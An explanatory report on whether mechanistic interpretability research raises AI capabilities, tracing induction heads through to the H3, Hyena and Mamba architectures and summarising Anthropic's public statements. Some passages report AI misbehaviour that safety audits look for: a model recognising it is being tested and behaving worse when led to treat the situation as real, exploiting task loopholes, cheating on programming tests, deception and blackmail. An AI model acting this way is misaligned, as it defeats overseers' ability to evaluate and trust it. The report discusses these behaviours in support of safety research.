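# Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Improve AI Capabilities?

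## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and what counts as a capabilities insight

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The field exists because engineers write a training procedure, which sets billions of internal numbers that no person chose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic with Chris Olah, repeats Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Olah began studying the internal workings of image-recognition networks at Google and continued at OpenAI. Researchers in that period found, for instance, an artificial neuron that responded to cars, and traced part of its response to other neurons that detected wheels below the car. Anthropic made this work central to its research and applied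 it to language models.

Anthropic pursues interpretability as safety research. People who can see how a system reaches its outputs have a better chance of catching deception or a hidden flaw before it does harm. But the same understanding might also help people build systems with greater capabilities, meaning systems that perform tasks better in general or give more performance for a fixed cost. When research done for another purpose, such as safety, raises capabilities, the gain is called a capabilities spillover.

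### How a transformer completes a sentence

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer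 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. If x_j is the vector at position j, a head adds this to the vector at position i:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The numbers A_ij, called the attention pattern, add up to one and determine how much the head copies from each position. The learned matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy into the destination. In the Dallas sentence, the network has to make its prediction at the word "is", which by itself gives no information about Texas, so attention heads have to copy to that position what the network has computed at "Dallas" and "capital".

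The other part is a feed-forward layer, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It typically has four neurons for every entry in the residual stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and the result determines how strongly the neuron adds its own pattern of numbers to the stream. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at "is" to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest one.

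Training repeats the same prediction task over an enormous amount of text. If the network gave the true next token a probability p, its error, or loss, is −log p, and the training software adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. No engineer enters the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, or a rule for looking up a state before its capital. So we can't tell from the correct answer alone how the network produced it. The network might have memorized the whole phrase from a web page, or it might have found the state first and then the capital.

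### Features, circuits and superposition

To tell these apart, researchers need units to describe the inside of a network. The basic unit is the feature, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. When the activity points strongly in the "Texas" direction, the Texas feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion is still fuzzy, and the field has no agreed formal definition. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one computation.

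In the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit with two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", activated features that promote the output "Austin". They then tested this circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, collected from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore does use Texas as an intermediate step, although a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it.

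This is good evidence about how the model handles one sentence, but Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit in a substitute model that only approximates the original. They also took the original's attention patterns as given, so the circuit doesn't explain why an attention head copies from one token rather than another. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

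Finding features is hard because single neurons rarely match single concepts. One neuron in an early image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once. A neuron then takes part in many unrelated features, so a researcher can learn little from its activity alone.

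The standard tool for separating a model's features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each of the model's activity vectors as a weighted sum of directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction represents a feature, and the training penalises using many at a time. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Sparse autoencoders are tools for examining a model, and inserting one into the model's computation makes the model worse because the reconstruction loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activity vectors in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, its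 predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Superposition is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that it was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of the early image networks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to find the original evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active) have one main job and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also reports that neurons are sparse and concisely describable. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as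 one job.

He observed that when engineers changed the architecture of image networks to help the deep layers learn better, those layers became easier to interpret as a side effect. So capabilities work can benefit interpretability, as well as the reverse.

### Looking inside and testing from outside

Testing a model from outside, by giving it prompts and examining the answers, can reveal a lot. If the model completes the sentence correctly for Oakland, Houston and a hundred other cities, it is unlikely to be relying on memorised phrases. But the answers don't show what steps the model took, and this kind of testing is least reliable for the most serious safety worries, such as deception. Amodei compares testing for deception this way to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because you may learn something from the reply but can't rely on it.

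Other methods examine a model's internals without reverse engineering them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a chosen concept, such as "Texas", in a model's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes probes and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, as useful clues but not mechanistic explanations by themselves. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. The Dallas study did all of this, and tested its hypotheses by changing a part and observing the output, which probing alone does not involve.

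Google DeepMind and Anthropic have recently put less emphasis on fully reverse-engineering models. Smith, Nanda and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), report that DeepMind's team has moved to problems more directly relevant to safety. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. This may change which findings could improve capabilities. General accounts of how transformers work will probably come more slowly, but methods that trace a fault to the training that caused it can also help train better models.

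This report asks about the effects of mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense, which means reverse engineering a trained network into parts and algorithms that people can understand. How much spillover into capabilities people find depends heavily on how broadly they define the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) counts even informal, ad hoc analysis of how networks behave, and under that definition every major innovation in AI owes something to interpretability. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) also draws the boundary broadly, giving DeepMind's Chinchilla paper as an example of the field's risks. The Chinchilla researchers trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured the loss to learn how to divide a fixed computing budget between size and data. The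 result was very valuable, but they got it without examining the inside of any model.

### The worry, and the kind of dual-use it concerns

Mckernon and Shovelain warn that "the better a model is understood, the easier it is to improve". Sharkey and colleagues, who are interpretability researchers themselves, list improved network design among the field's goals, through methods such as skipping computations that don't affect the output or choosing better training data. Goodfire, a company built around this idea, describes its mission as building powerful and safe AI by understanding it, not by scaling alone.

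AI has improved enormously without such understanding. Sharkey and colleagues say that developers need only design the training process, and that almost none of them know the mechanisms that result. Engineers try variants, measure the loss and keep what works, and much of the remaining progress has come from larger models and more data. So the worry can be correct in principle but small in practice. An interpretability finding speeds up AI progress only if it shows engineers something that trial and error would have missed or found later.

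Research is dual-use when it is useful for making AI both safer and more capable. People also use the term, in a different sense, for knowledge a model holds, such as virology, which can help someone develop a vaccine or design a pathogen. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experimental method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method confines each dual-use subject to its own removable block of neurons during training. Deleting the virology block removed the model's knowledge of virology and left its general performance intact.

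The danger of dual-use knowledge comes from a user who extracts it from a finished model, and developers can respond by restricting access. Dual-use research can help an engineer who reads a paper build a stronger model, which restricting access to the finished model does not prevent. Research on dual-use knowledge need not be dual-use itself. The removable blocks, for example, deal with dual-use knowledge but offer little to an engineer who wants better performance. The debate over interpretability and capabilities concerns only dual-use research.

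### Five tests for a capabilities insight

A capabilities insight is a finding that lets people build a system that performs better at the same cost, or equally well at a lower one. Claims that interpretability has produced such insights range from a citation in an introduction to a measured saving in a working product. Five tests help to sort them:

1. Credit: the people who made the improvement say that an interpretability finding led them to it.
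2. Design: the finding determined a choice in what they built, which would otherwise have been different.
3. Gain: the result beats a baseline of equal cost, meaning an ordinary system with the same size, training computation and running cost, and as much tuning.
4. Adoption: the developers of leading models use it.
5. Need: without the finding, the result would not have come about as soon.

Of the five tests, credit is the easiest to check but provides the weakest evidence. Mckernon and Shovelain relay a report that two capabilities papers cited induction heads, a type of attention head that Anthropic's researchers described, as a core motivation, and that the papers' authors confirmed this. That establishes credit but doesn't settle the other four tests. Interpretability research can also influence capabilities work without being credited, since companies don't publish everything that guided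 them.

The gain test catches a common weakness, the lack of baselines that use no interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues relay the criticism that interpretability researchers often omit these baselines, and they wrote in January 2025 that interpretability-based methods did not yet outperform them. Adoption is hard to judge from outside because leading developers keep many design details private. Models with published weights and technical reports give the clearest view. Need is the hardest to judge because it depends on what would have happened without the interpretability research. The best evidence is usually whether another group reached the same result at about the same time without looking inside a model.

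Counting citations can overstate how much interpretability has improved AI, as an invented example shows. Interpretability researchers publish a finding that a few attention heads in the middle layers carry "Texas" forward to the end of the Dallas sentence. A year later, an engineering team releases a model with twice as many heads in its middle layers, and its paper cites the Dallas finding as the source of the idea. The paper meets the criterion of credit, but the finding did not determine the design. The team chose the layout through an automated search of forty candidates, and it would have run the same search without the finding. The new model answers 3% more test questions correctly than the old one, but it is also 20% larger, and an ordinary model enlarged by 20% does just as well, so there is no gain at equal size. No leading developer adopts the layout, and another group that had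 never studied circuits had published it six months earlier.

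## What Anthropic says about interpretability and capabilities

Anthropic presents interpretability as safety research, but its leaders have acknowledged that it could raise capabilities. Their emphasis has changed as the work matured. In 2021 Olah could not point to a convincing case of interpretability improving a model. By January 2026 Anthropic was using it to check new models before release.

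### Olah's view in 2021

Soon after Anthropic announced itself, Rob Wiblin interviewed Olah for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Wiblin asked whether anyone had used interpretability to make a system work better or more reliably. Olah replied that researchers had caught things worth worrying about, but he didn't know of a case where they had gone on to fix the problem or otherwise improve the system. He hoped that understanding a network would one day become an ordinary tool for improving it, but he called that prospect a double-edged sword because he liked that his research "generally hasn't made models more capable".

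This is close to a claim that interpretability has little dual use, but Olah was describing results up to 2021, when researchers understood only small parts of networks. The largest circuit they had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the largest language models contained hundreds of billions. Olah said that researchers could take a small piece they understood thoroughly, write its weights by hand in a network where every weight was set to zero, and put the result into the original network in place of that piece. People who could do this for a large share of a language model could probably also correct some of its mistakes by hand, or build its useful parts into a model that needs less compute. So the lack of capabilities gains by 2021 is weak evidence about what a mature science of interpretability would make possible.

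Olah told 80,000 Hours that safety and capabilities are "very intertwined" if the aim is to make large AI systems safe, and he did not think a company could neatly separate the two kinds of work. He worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, but he did not regard progress in capabilities as harmful in itself. He thought a company's conduct affected that risk more than the share of its staff who work on large models. For example, a flashy demonstration may attract far more investment into AI than a dry technical result. By that standard, an interpretability paper usually adds less to the race than a product launch does, even if engineers learn something from the paper.

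### Three classes of research

Anthropic sorts its research into three classes in its essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It calls a system aligned when the system behaves in accordance with human values, including being helpful, honest and harmless.

| Class | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI systems better at any sort of task | More efficient language models; better algorithms for learning by trial and error |
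| Alignment capabilities | Develop training methods that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer; Constitutional AI, which trains it to follow written principles |
| Alignment science | Find out whether systems are really aligned and how well the training methods work | Mechanistic interpretability; red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour |

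Anthropic says that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. It says it is careful about demonstrating capabilities for the same reason. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

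Anthropic counts interpretability as alignment science because it is meant to find flaws in training methods. A model that passes even very hard tests, including ones that tempt it to misbehave when it seems safe to do so, may be aligned or may only be pretending. Anthropic thinks other methods can almost never distinguish the two, and that interpretability makes the task merely very difficult. The company calls its investment in interpretability a "big, risky bet" and hopes researchers will eventually audit models much as programmers review code.

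These classes sort research by its purpose, but whether research is dual use depends on its effects. A method can therefore count as safety research in Anthropic's scheme and still produce a large capabilities spillover. RLHF, for example, made language models much more useful to customers. People in the safety community have argued for years about whether it "really" was safety research, and Anthropic believes it was, partly because later safety methods built on it.

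The essay implies that interpretability is less dual-use than RLHF. Anthropic writes that alignment capabilities methods are often economically valuable, and does not say this about alignment science. But the essay does not rank interpretability among the least dual-use kinds of safety research, a stronger claim that would need a comparison with work such as red-teaming. Some of the interpretability results the essay reports also concern how models become capable. One is a mechanism that seems to account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

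### What Anthropic publishes

Soon after the essay came out, a reader asked in a public online discussion what Anthropic would and wouldn't publish. The reader thought much of Claude's usefulness probably came from RLHF, so by holding Claude back in 2022, Anthropic had in effect also withheld alignment research. The reader also suggested more caution with interpretability, because a Stanford group had just credited Anthropic's interpretability papers with inspiring a new architecture.

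Olah answered that Anthropic does not treat any whole area of research as safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities. Difficult cases go through a formal review for infohazards, meaning information that can do harm by spreading. Olah declined to discuss in detail what the company considers safe because he thought doing so would be irresponsible.

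Interpretability research has no automatic exemption from the case-by-case rule. In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic planned to share its safety work, and the rule limits that plan. The rule also fits the goal Anthropic set in its essay, to speed up safety work more than other AI research. Under that goal, a finding with some capabilities value is still worth publishing if it helps safety enough.

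If Anthropic applies the rule consistently, it is least likely to publish the interpretability findings with the most obvious capabilities value, so its published papers would understate the spillover. People outside the company can't tell by how much, or whether Anthropic has withheld any such finding.

### Assessing a model and modifying it

In August 2023, in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the optimistic case for Anthropic relied on interpretability helping capabilities. "I don't think so at all," Amodei replied. He said that interpretability could help capabilities in principle, and that Anthropic might choose not to talk about it if it did. The idea had not occurred to him or the other founders when they started the company, he said. They saw themselves as good at building larger models and doing safety work on them, and he thought Anthropic's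 main advantage was its high concentration of talented staff.

Patel asked what Anthropic's success depended on. Interpretability could have helped Anthropic build better models without being essential to its success, so Amodei's "no" doesn't settle whether it did. Given his remark about not discussing such a benefit, Anthropic's silence isn't evidence that there was none, but the remark was hypothetical and so isn't evidence of a secret breakthrough.

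Earlier in the same conversation, Amodei gave what is probably the best argument that interpretability has low dual use, although he was explaining why it matters for safety. He drew on machine learning's distinction between the training set, the examples a model is fitted to, and the test set, the separate examples used to check it. Researchers need the test set because a model can do well on examples it has practised without having learned anything general. Alignment has the same problem, since a model may behave well in every situation its developers trained it for and badly in a new one.

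In this comparison, methods such as RLHF are the training set, because they change the model until it behaves well, and interpretability is the test set. Amodei told Patel that interpretability is "more like an X-ray of the model than modification of the model", and that it is the only method that could work this way even in principle. He added that developers should never train a model to look good on the test, because the test would then no longer be independent.

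A better training method usually makes a model do what its users want more often, so it improves the product as well as its safety. Inspecting a model with interpretability tools does not change it. If Anthropic finds a hidden tendency to deceive, it learns that it should not release the model, but the model is no more capable than before.

The argument is weaker once people act on what the scan reveals. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei describes a cycle in which developers would scan a model, treat its problems with further training and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. He expects a future scan to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and also the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole". A developer who learned from such a scan why a model was bad at long calculations, for example, would have reason to fix that too.

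The X-ray comparison also leaves out what researchers learn about neural networks in general. Patel asked Amodei what happens inside a model when it suddenly becomes able to add. Amodei said that nobody knew. He noted that the probability of the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts to get sums right, so the underlying process seems to be gradual. He suggested that a weak circuit for addition might grow stronger, and said this was one of the questions interpretability researchers were trying to answer. An answer would be knowledge about how capabilities form, which engineers could apply to the next model they train even if nobody modified the model that researchers studied.

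Amodei was more definite that advances in capabilities help interpretability. He told Patel that interpretability had made a lot of progress without the most advanced models, but that powerful models had begun to help by interpreting the parts of weaker ones, which he had not expected three years earlier. Anthropic uses this point to justify building advanced models, arguing that better models lead to better safety research.

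### Interpretability as a commercial advantage

By April 2025 Amodei was urging the whole industry to invest in interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations for decisions, and that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more themselves.

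Some readers concerned about AI safety took this as a concession that interpretability helps capabilities. One had doubted this because they hadn't expected interpretability techniques to be good enough to matter much compared with direct capabilities research, but wrote that Amodei's plan might be a reason to reconsider. Another complained that the essay embraced a short-term capabilities advantage while presenting it as safety.

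But a commercial advantage is not necessarily a gain in capabilities. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions and so rules out models that nobody can see into. If two companies sell models that judge loan applications equally accurately, but only one can show which facts about an applicant led to each decision, lenders will buy that company's model. The company could spend the extra revenue on training a larger model, but that is true of revenue from any popular product.

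Other uses in the essay are closer to capabilities work. Amodei thinks interpretability could help put bounds on the range of errors a model might make, which would allow models to be used in financial and safety-critical work where a few mistakes can do great harm. Using this knowledge only to decide where to deploy a model doesn't change the model, but using it to remove errors makes the model better at its tasks, which is a capabilities gain.

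The plan was also less new than some readers assumed. In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that the economic value of AI had so far depended on whether models could do anything useful, but that the bottleneck was shifting to their unreliability and to people's lack of understanding of how they worked. He hoped that Anthropic could earn money by solving those problems. The 2025 passage is weak evidence of spillover because Amodei was stating an intention, in an essay meant to persuade rivals to invest, and named no product that interpretability had improved and no measured gain.

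### Audits of new models

Anthropic's main reported use of interpretability on its own models is in safety audits. Amodei described a trial run in 2025 in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Amodei did not compare these teams with teams that worked without the tools, so the exercise shows that interpretability can help an investigation but not how much.

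In January 2026, Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic had begun using interpretability to improve its safeguards and to audit new models before releasing them. The auditors look for evidence of deception, scheming, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently during tests.

During checks before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was able to recognise that it was being tested, and a model that can do this might behave well only during tests. Amodei describes how Anthropic's interpretability team investigated the problem by altering a test model's internal activity so that it would treat the situation as real. The model then behaved worse, which showed that its ordinary test results had made it look safer than it was. The researchers made this change only to measure the model, and it would not help an engineer improve performance.

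An audit can still lead to a better product. Amodei recommends alternating between improving Claude's training and using interpretability to look for problems that remain. His examples of misbehaviour in AI models include deception and blackmail, but also laziness and cheating in software tasks. A model that cheats might pass a programming test by exploiting a loophole instead of writing a working program. If an audit uncovers this habit and developers train it away, the model becomes both better aligned and better at programming.

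Amodei grants that the science of steering models "can have some commercial benefits". He uses "steering" broadly, for all the ways of shaping a model's behaviour, including training. He does not think these benefits are large enough to protect safety work from competition between companies, so he wants legislation requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He also points out that Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model, take a lot of effort that the company could have spent on gaining a commercial advantage. If he expected safety research to bring large gains in capabilities, he would have less reason to worry that competition would crowd it out.

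## Induction heads and the design of new architectures

The best-documented case of an interpretability finding leading to a new model design began at Anthropic. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described a circuit called an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these circuits may account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. By the end of 2022, a Stanford-led group had used the finding to identify abilities that a less computationally intensive type of network lacked, and had designed a layer that provided them.

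### How an induction head works

Given the text "Harry Potter sighed. Harry", a reader who had never heard of Harry Potter would still guess that "Potter" comes next, because it followed "Harry" the first time. In general, the pattern A B … A leads to the prediction B. Counting the full stop, the text has five tokens, with the first "Harry" as token 1 and the second as token 5.

A transformer makes this guess with two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The stream at position 2 then contains information about both the token there, "Potter", and the token before it, "Harry".

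The later one is the induction head itself. Any attention head decides where to copy from by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key, computed at each earlier position:

A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j), where q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j

The softmax turns these scores into the attention pattern, which gives the largest share to the position whose key best matches the query. In an induction head, the query at position 5 represents "Harry". The key at position 2 also represents "Harry", because the matrix W_K reads the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote. Position 2 therefore gets the highest score. The head copies the token at that position, "Potter", which raises the probability of "Potter" as the next word.

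This takes at least two layers. A head in the first layer can use only the tokens themselves, so it could match the second "Harry" to the first, but copying from there would give "Harry Harry". The key has to carry information about the preceding token, and an earlier head has to put it there.

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes it more likely to be predicted next. The rule can also make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter", and models with induction heads predict "Potter" worse than models without them.

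### How much in-context learning they explain

Olsson and colleagues trained 34 transformers and saved snapshots of each during training. They measured in-context learning as a model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the later token was only slightly easier to predict, with a gap below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. With a gap of 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start.

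Induction heads appeared in the same window, which covers perhaps 1 to 2% of a large model's training. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. It causes a visible bump in the overall loss curve, where most new skills would not show up. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had neither this bump nor the jump in in-context learning.

Two things that appear together may share a cause. Perhaps the model learns at that moment how to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are only one result. To test the link, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could blend the previous position's key into the current one:

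k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ squeezes it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, the model doesn't have to learn a previous-token head. One-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers made the change to test cause and effect, but it was also a small piece of architecture design, because they had found an algorithm inside a network and altered the network to make that algorithm easier to learn.

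The strongest evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning comes from small models without MLPs, where removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) rates the evidence as "strong, causal" for these models, "medium, causal" for small models with MLPs, and "medium, correlational" for large models, on which the researchers did not run such deletions. In large models, other kinds of head that work across layers may form at the same time and account for more of the in-context learning.

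"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives suggestive examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copies random sequences also translates between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation comes next. On an invented classification task, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the correct category. These cases make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

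The simple account turned out to be incomplete even in a two-layer model without MLPs. Researchers later tested it using a method called causal scrubbing, in which they fed data from an unrelated text to every part of the computation that the account treats as irrelevant, then measured how much of the induction heads' contribution survived. If the account were complete, nearly all of it would have survived. When they tested the account's claims separately, 90% survived for the claim about what the heads copy, 79% for the claim about the keys and 51% for the claim about the queries. When they tested all three together, only 35% survived. With a broader account, in which the heads match on the last few tokens and draw on several first-layer heads, 89% survived.

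This matters less to an engineer than to someone who wants to audit a model. An engineer designing a new architecture needs to know what the circuit does and whether that function is important, but the new architecture can perform it with different wiring.

### What state space models were missing

Attention is expensive because a transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length n. At n = 8,192, n² is about 67 million. A state space model avoids the comparisons by carrying a fixed-size summary of the text forward:

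h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t,  y_t = C h_t

The matrix A sets how much of the old summary h to keep, B sets what to add from the current token x, and C sets what to read out. In the early versions these matrices were the same at every step, so the whole calculation is a convolution, which software can compute for all positions at once in about n log₂ n steps. At n = 8,192 that is about 106,000 steps, roughly 630 times fewer than n², ignoring constant factors. When generating text, the model needs only the current summary, while a transformer has to store data for every earlier token.

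But state space models were poor at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) asked whether this was a real limitation or whether transformers were ahead because they had received years of tuning. They used two small artificial tasks and justified the choice by citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that variants of these tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction head task, a special marker appears once in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a key, "a", and must answer "2".

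The table gives their results. The first two columns show the accuracy of two-layer models on the tasks. The last shows perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary web text for models of about 125 million parameters that were all trained the same way. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

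| Model | Induction head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

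Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities, remembering the token that came after a particular event and comparing tokens across the text. Their new layer, H3, supplies both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three different projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state space model that delays its input by one step, so when the layer reaches "2" in the pair "a 2", SSM_shift outputs the key of "a". Multiplying that key by V stores the value of "2" in the part of the memory set aside for "a", and SSM_diag keeps it there for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q selects only that part.

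The delay plays the same role as the previous-token head. Fu and colleagues draw this parallel in an appendix, where they sketch how two attention layers solve associative recall. They base the sketch on Olsson and colleagues' construction and note that the first layer's attention pattern approximates H3's shift matrix.

On web text, H3 narrowed the perplexity gap with transformers from more than three points to 0.4. But on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a pure H3 model given no worked examples averaged 40.4%, while GPT-Neo, an ordinary transformer of the same size, averaged 50.8%. The version that beat transformers was a hybrid that kept two attention layers, and it scored 53.9%.

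The hybrid rows of the table complicate the case for crediting induction heads. Gated State Spaces failed the induction task almost completely, yet with two attention layers added it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. Two attention layers seem able to handle most of the recall, so the other layers hardly need the ability H3 was built to provide.

Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public text collection, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo. This comparison is less controlled than the one on web text, because the two projects trained their models separately. When Fu and colleagues trained a small hybrid and a small transformer on the same 15 billion tokens, the hybrid still did better, with a perplexity of 10.2 against 10.7. A hybrid of 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast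 as a similar transformer. That speed came from the fixed-size summary, which was not based on induction heads. The interpretability finding contributed a way to raise the quality of a fast design that had been too weak to use.

### Hyena and Mamba

Two months later, an overlapping group extended this approach in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They describe their test tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and they added harder versions with longer texts and larger vocabularies. Hyena replaces attention with long convolutions, whose filters a small network generates, alternating with entry-by-entry multiplication by projections of the input. H3 is a special case of this design. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

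At 355 million parameters, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, against 9.1 for a standard transformer, with 18% fewer arithmetic operations in training (reported as 20%). At the smaller size tested, it saved almost none. At 8,192 tokens the theoretical saving is several hundredfold, but because of constant factors Hyena ran only five times as fast as ordinary attention and twice as fast as a well-optimised version. Below about 2,000 tokens, attention was faster. The speed-up reached a hundredfold only at 64,000 tokens.

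Poli and colleagues found that ranking architectures by their total score on the artificial tasks gave the same order as ranking them on real text. This side observation is perhaps the most useful result for engineers. If it holds in general, a researcher can screen many designs on small models in hours and save the expensive training runs for the promising ones.

The most influential design in this line is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023). Gu and Dao argue that the earlier models' deeper fault was that their matrices were the same at every step, so the text could not change what the model kept or discarded. They motivate their fix with the induction head task, which they describe as surprisingly predictive of in-context learning, and selective copying, in which the model must remember certain tokens scattered at random among filler.

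Mamba computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. At each step it multiplies its old summary by exp(ΔA), where A is negative. With A = −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old summary, and 5 keeps less than 1%. So the model can ignore a filler word, or clear its memory at the start of a new document. On the selective copying task, the older S4 model scored 18.3%, H3 57.0% and Mamba 99.8%. Letting B, C and Δ depend on the input in S4, without the rest of Mamba's design, gave 97.0%, which is good evidence that the input-dependence fixed the fault.

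The change also made the convolution shortcut unusable, so Gu and Dao needed a new algorithm to make Mamba fast on graphics processors. Without that algorithm, which has no connection with interpretability, the selection mechanism would have been too slow to be useful.

On the induction task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and still answered perfectly at about a million. No other model worked beyond twice its training length, although the researchers ran out of memory to test the attention models beyond 16,384 tokens. The result is striking but narrow, because the task requires remembering only one token. Mamba's fixed-size summary can't hold an unlimited amount of text, so if a long enough passage appears twice, Mamba must eventually fail to reproduce it, while a transformer can look back at the original. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token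 Selection* (2024) includes a proof that some state space model solves the single-token task for every input. Other theorists have proved that recurrent networks can't solve associative recall in general, even if they write out their reasoning, and that adding one transformer layer is enough to overcome this limit.

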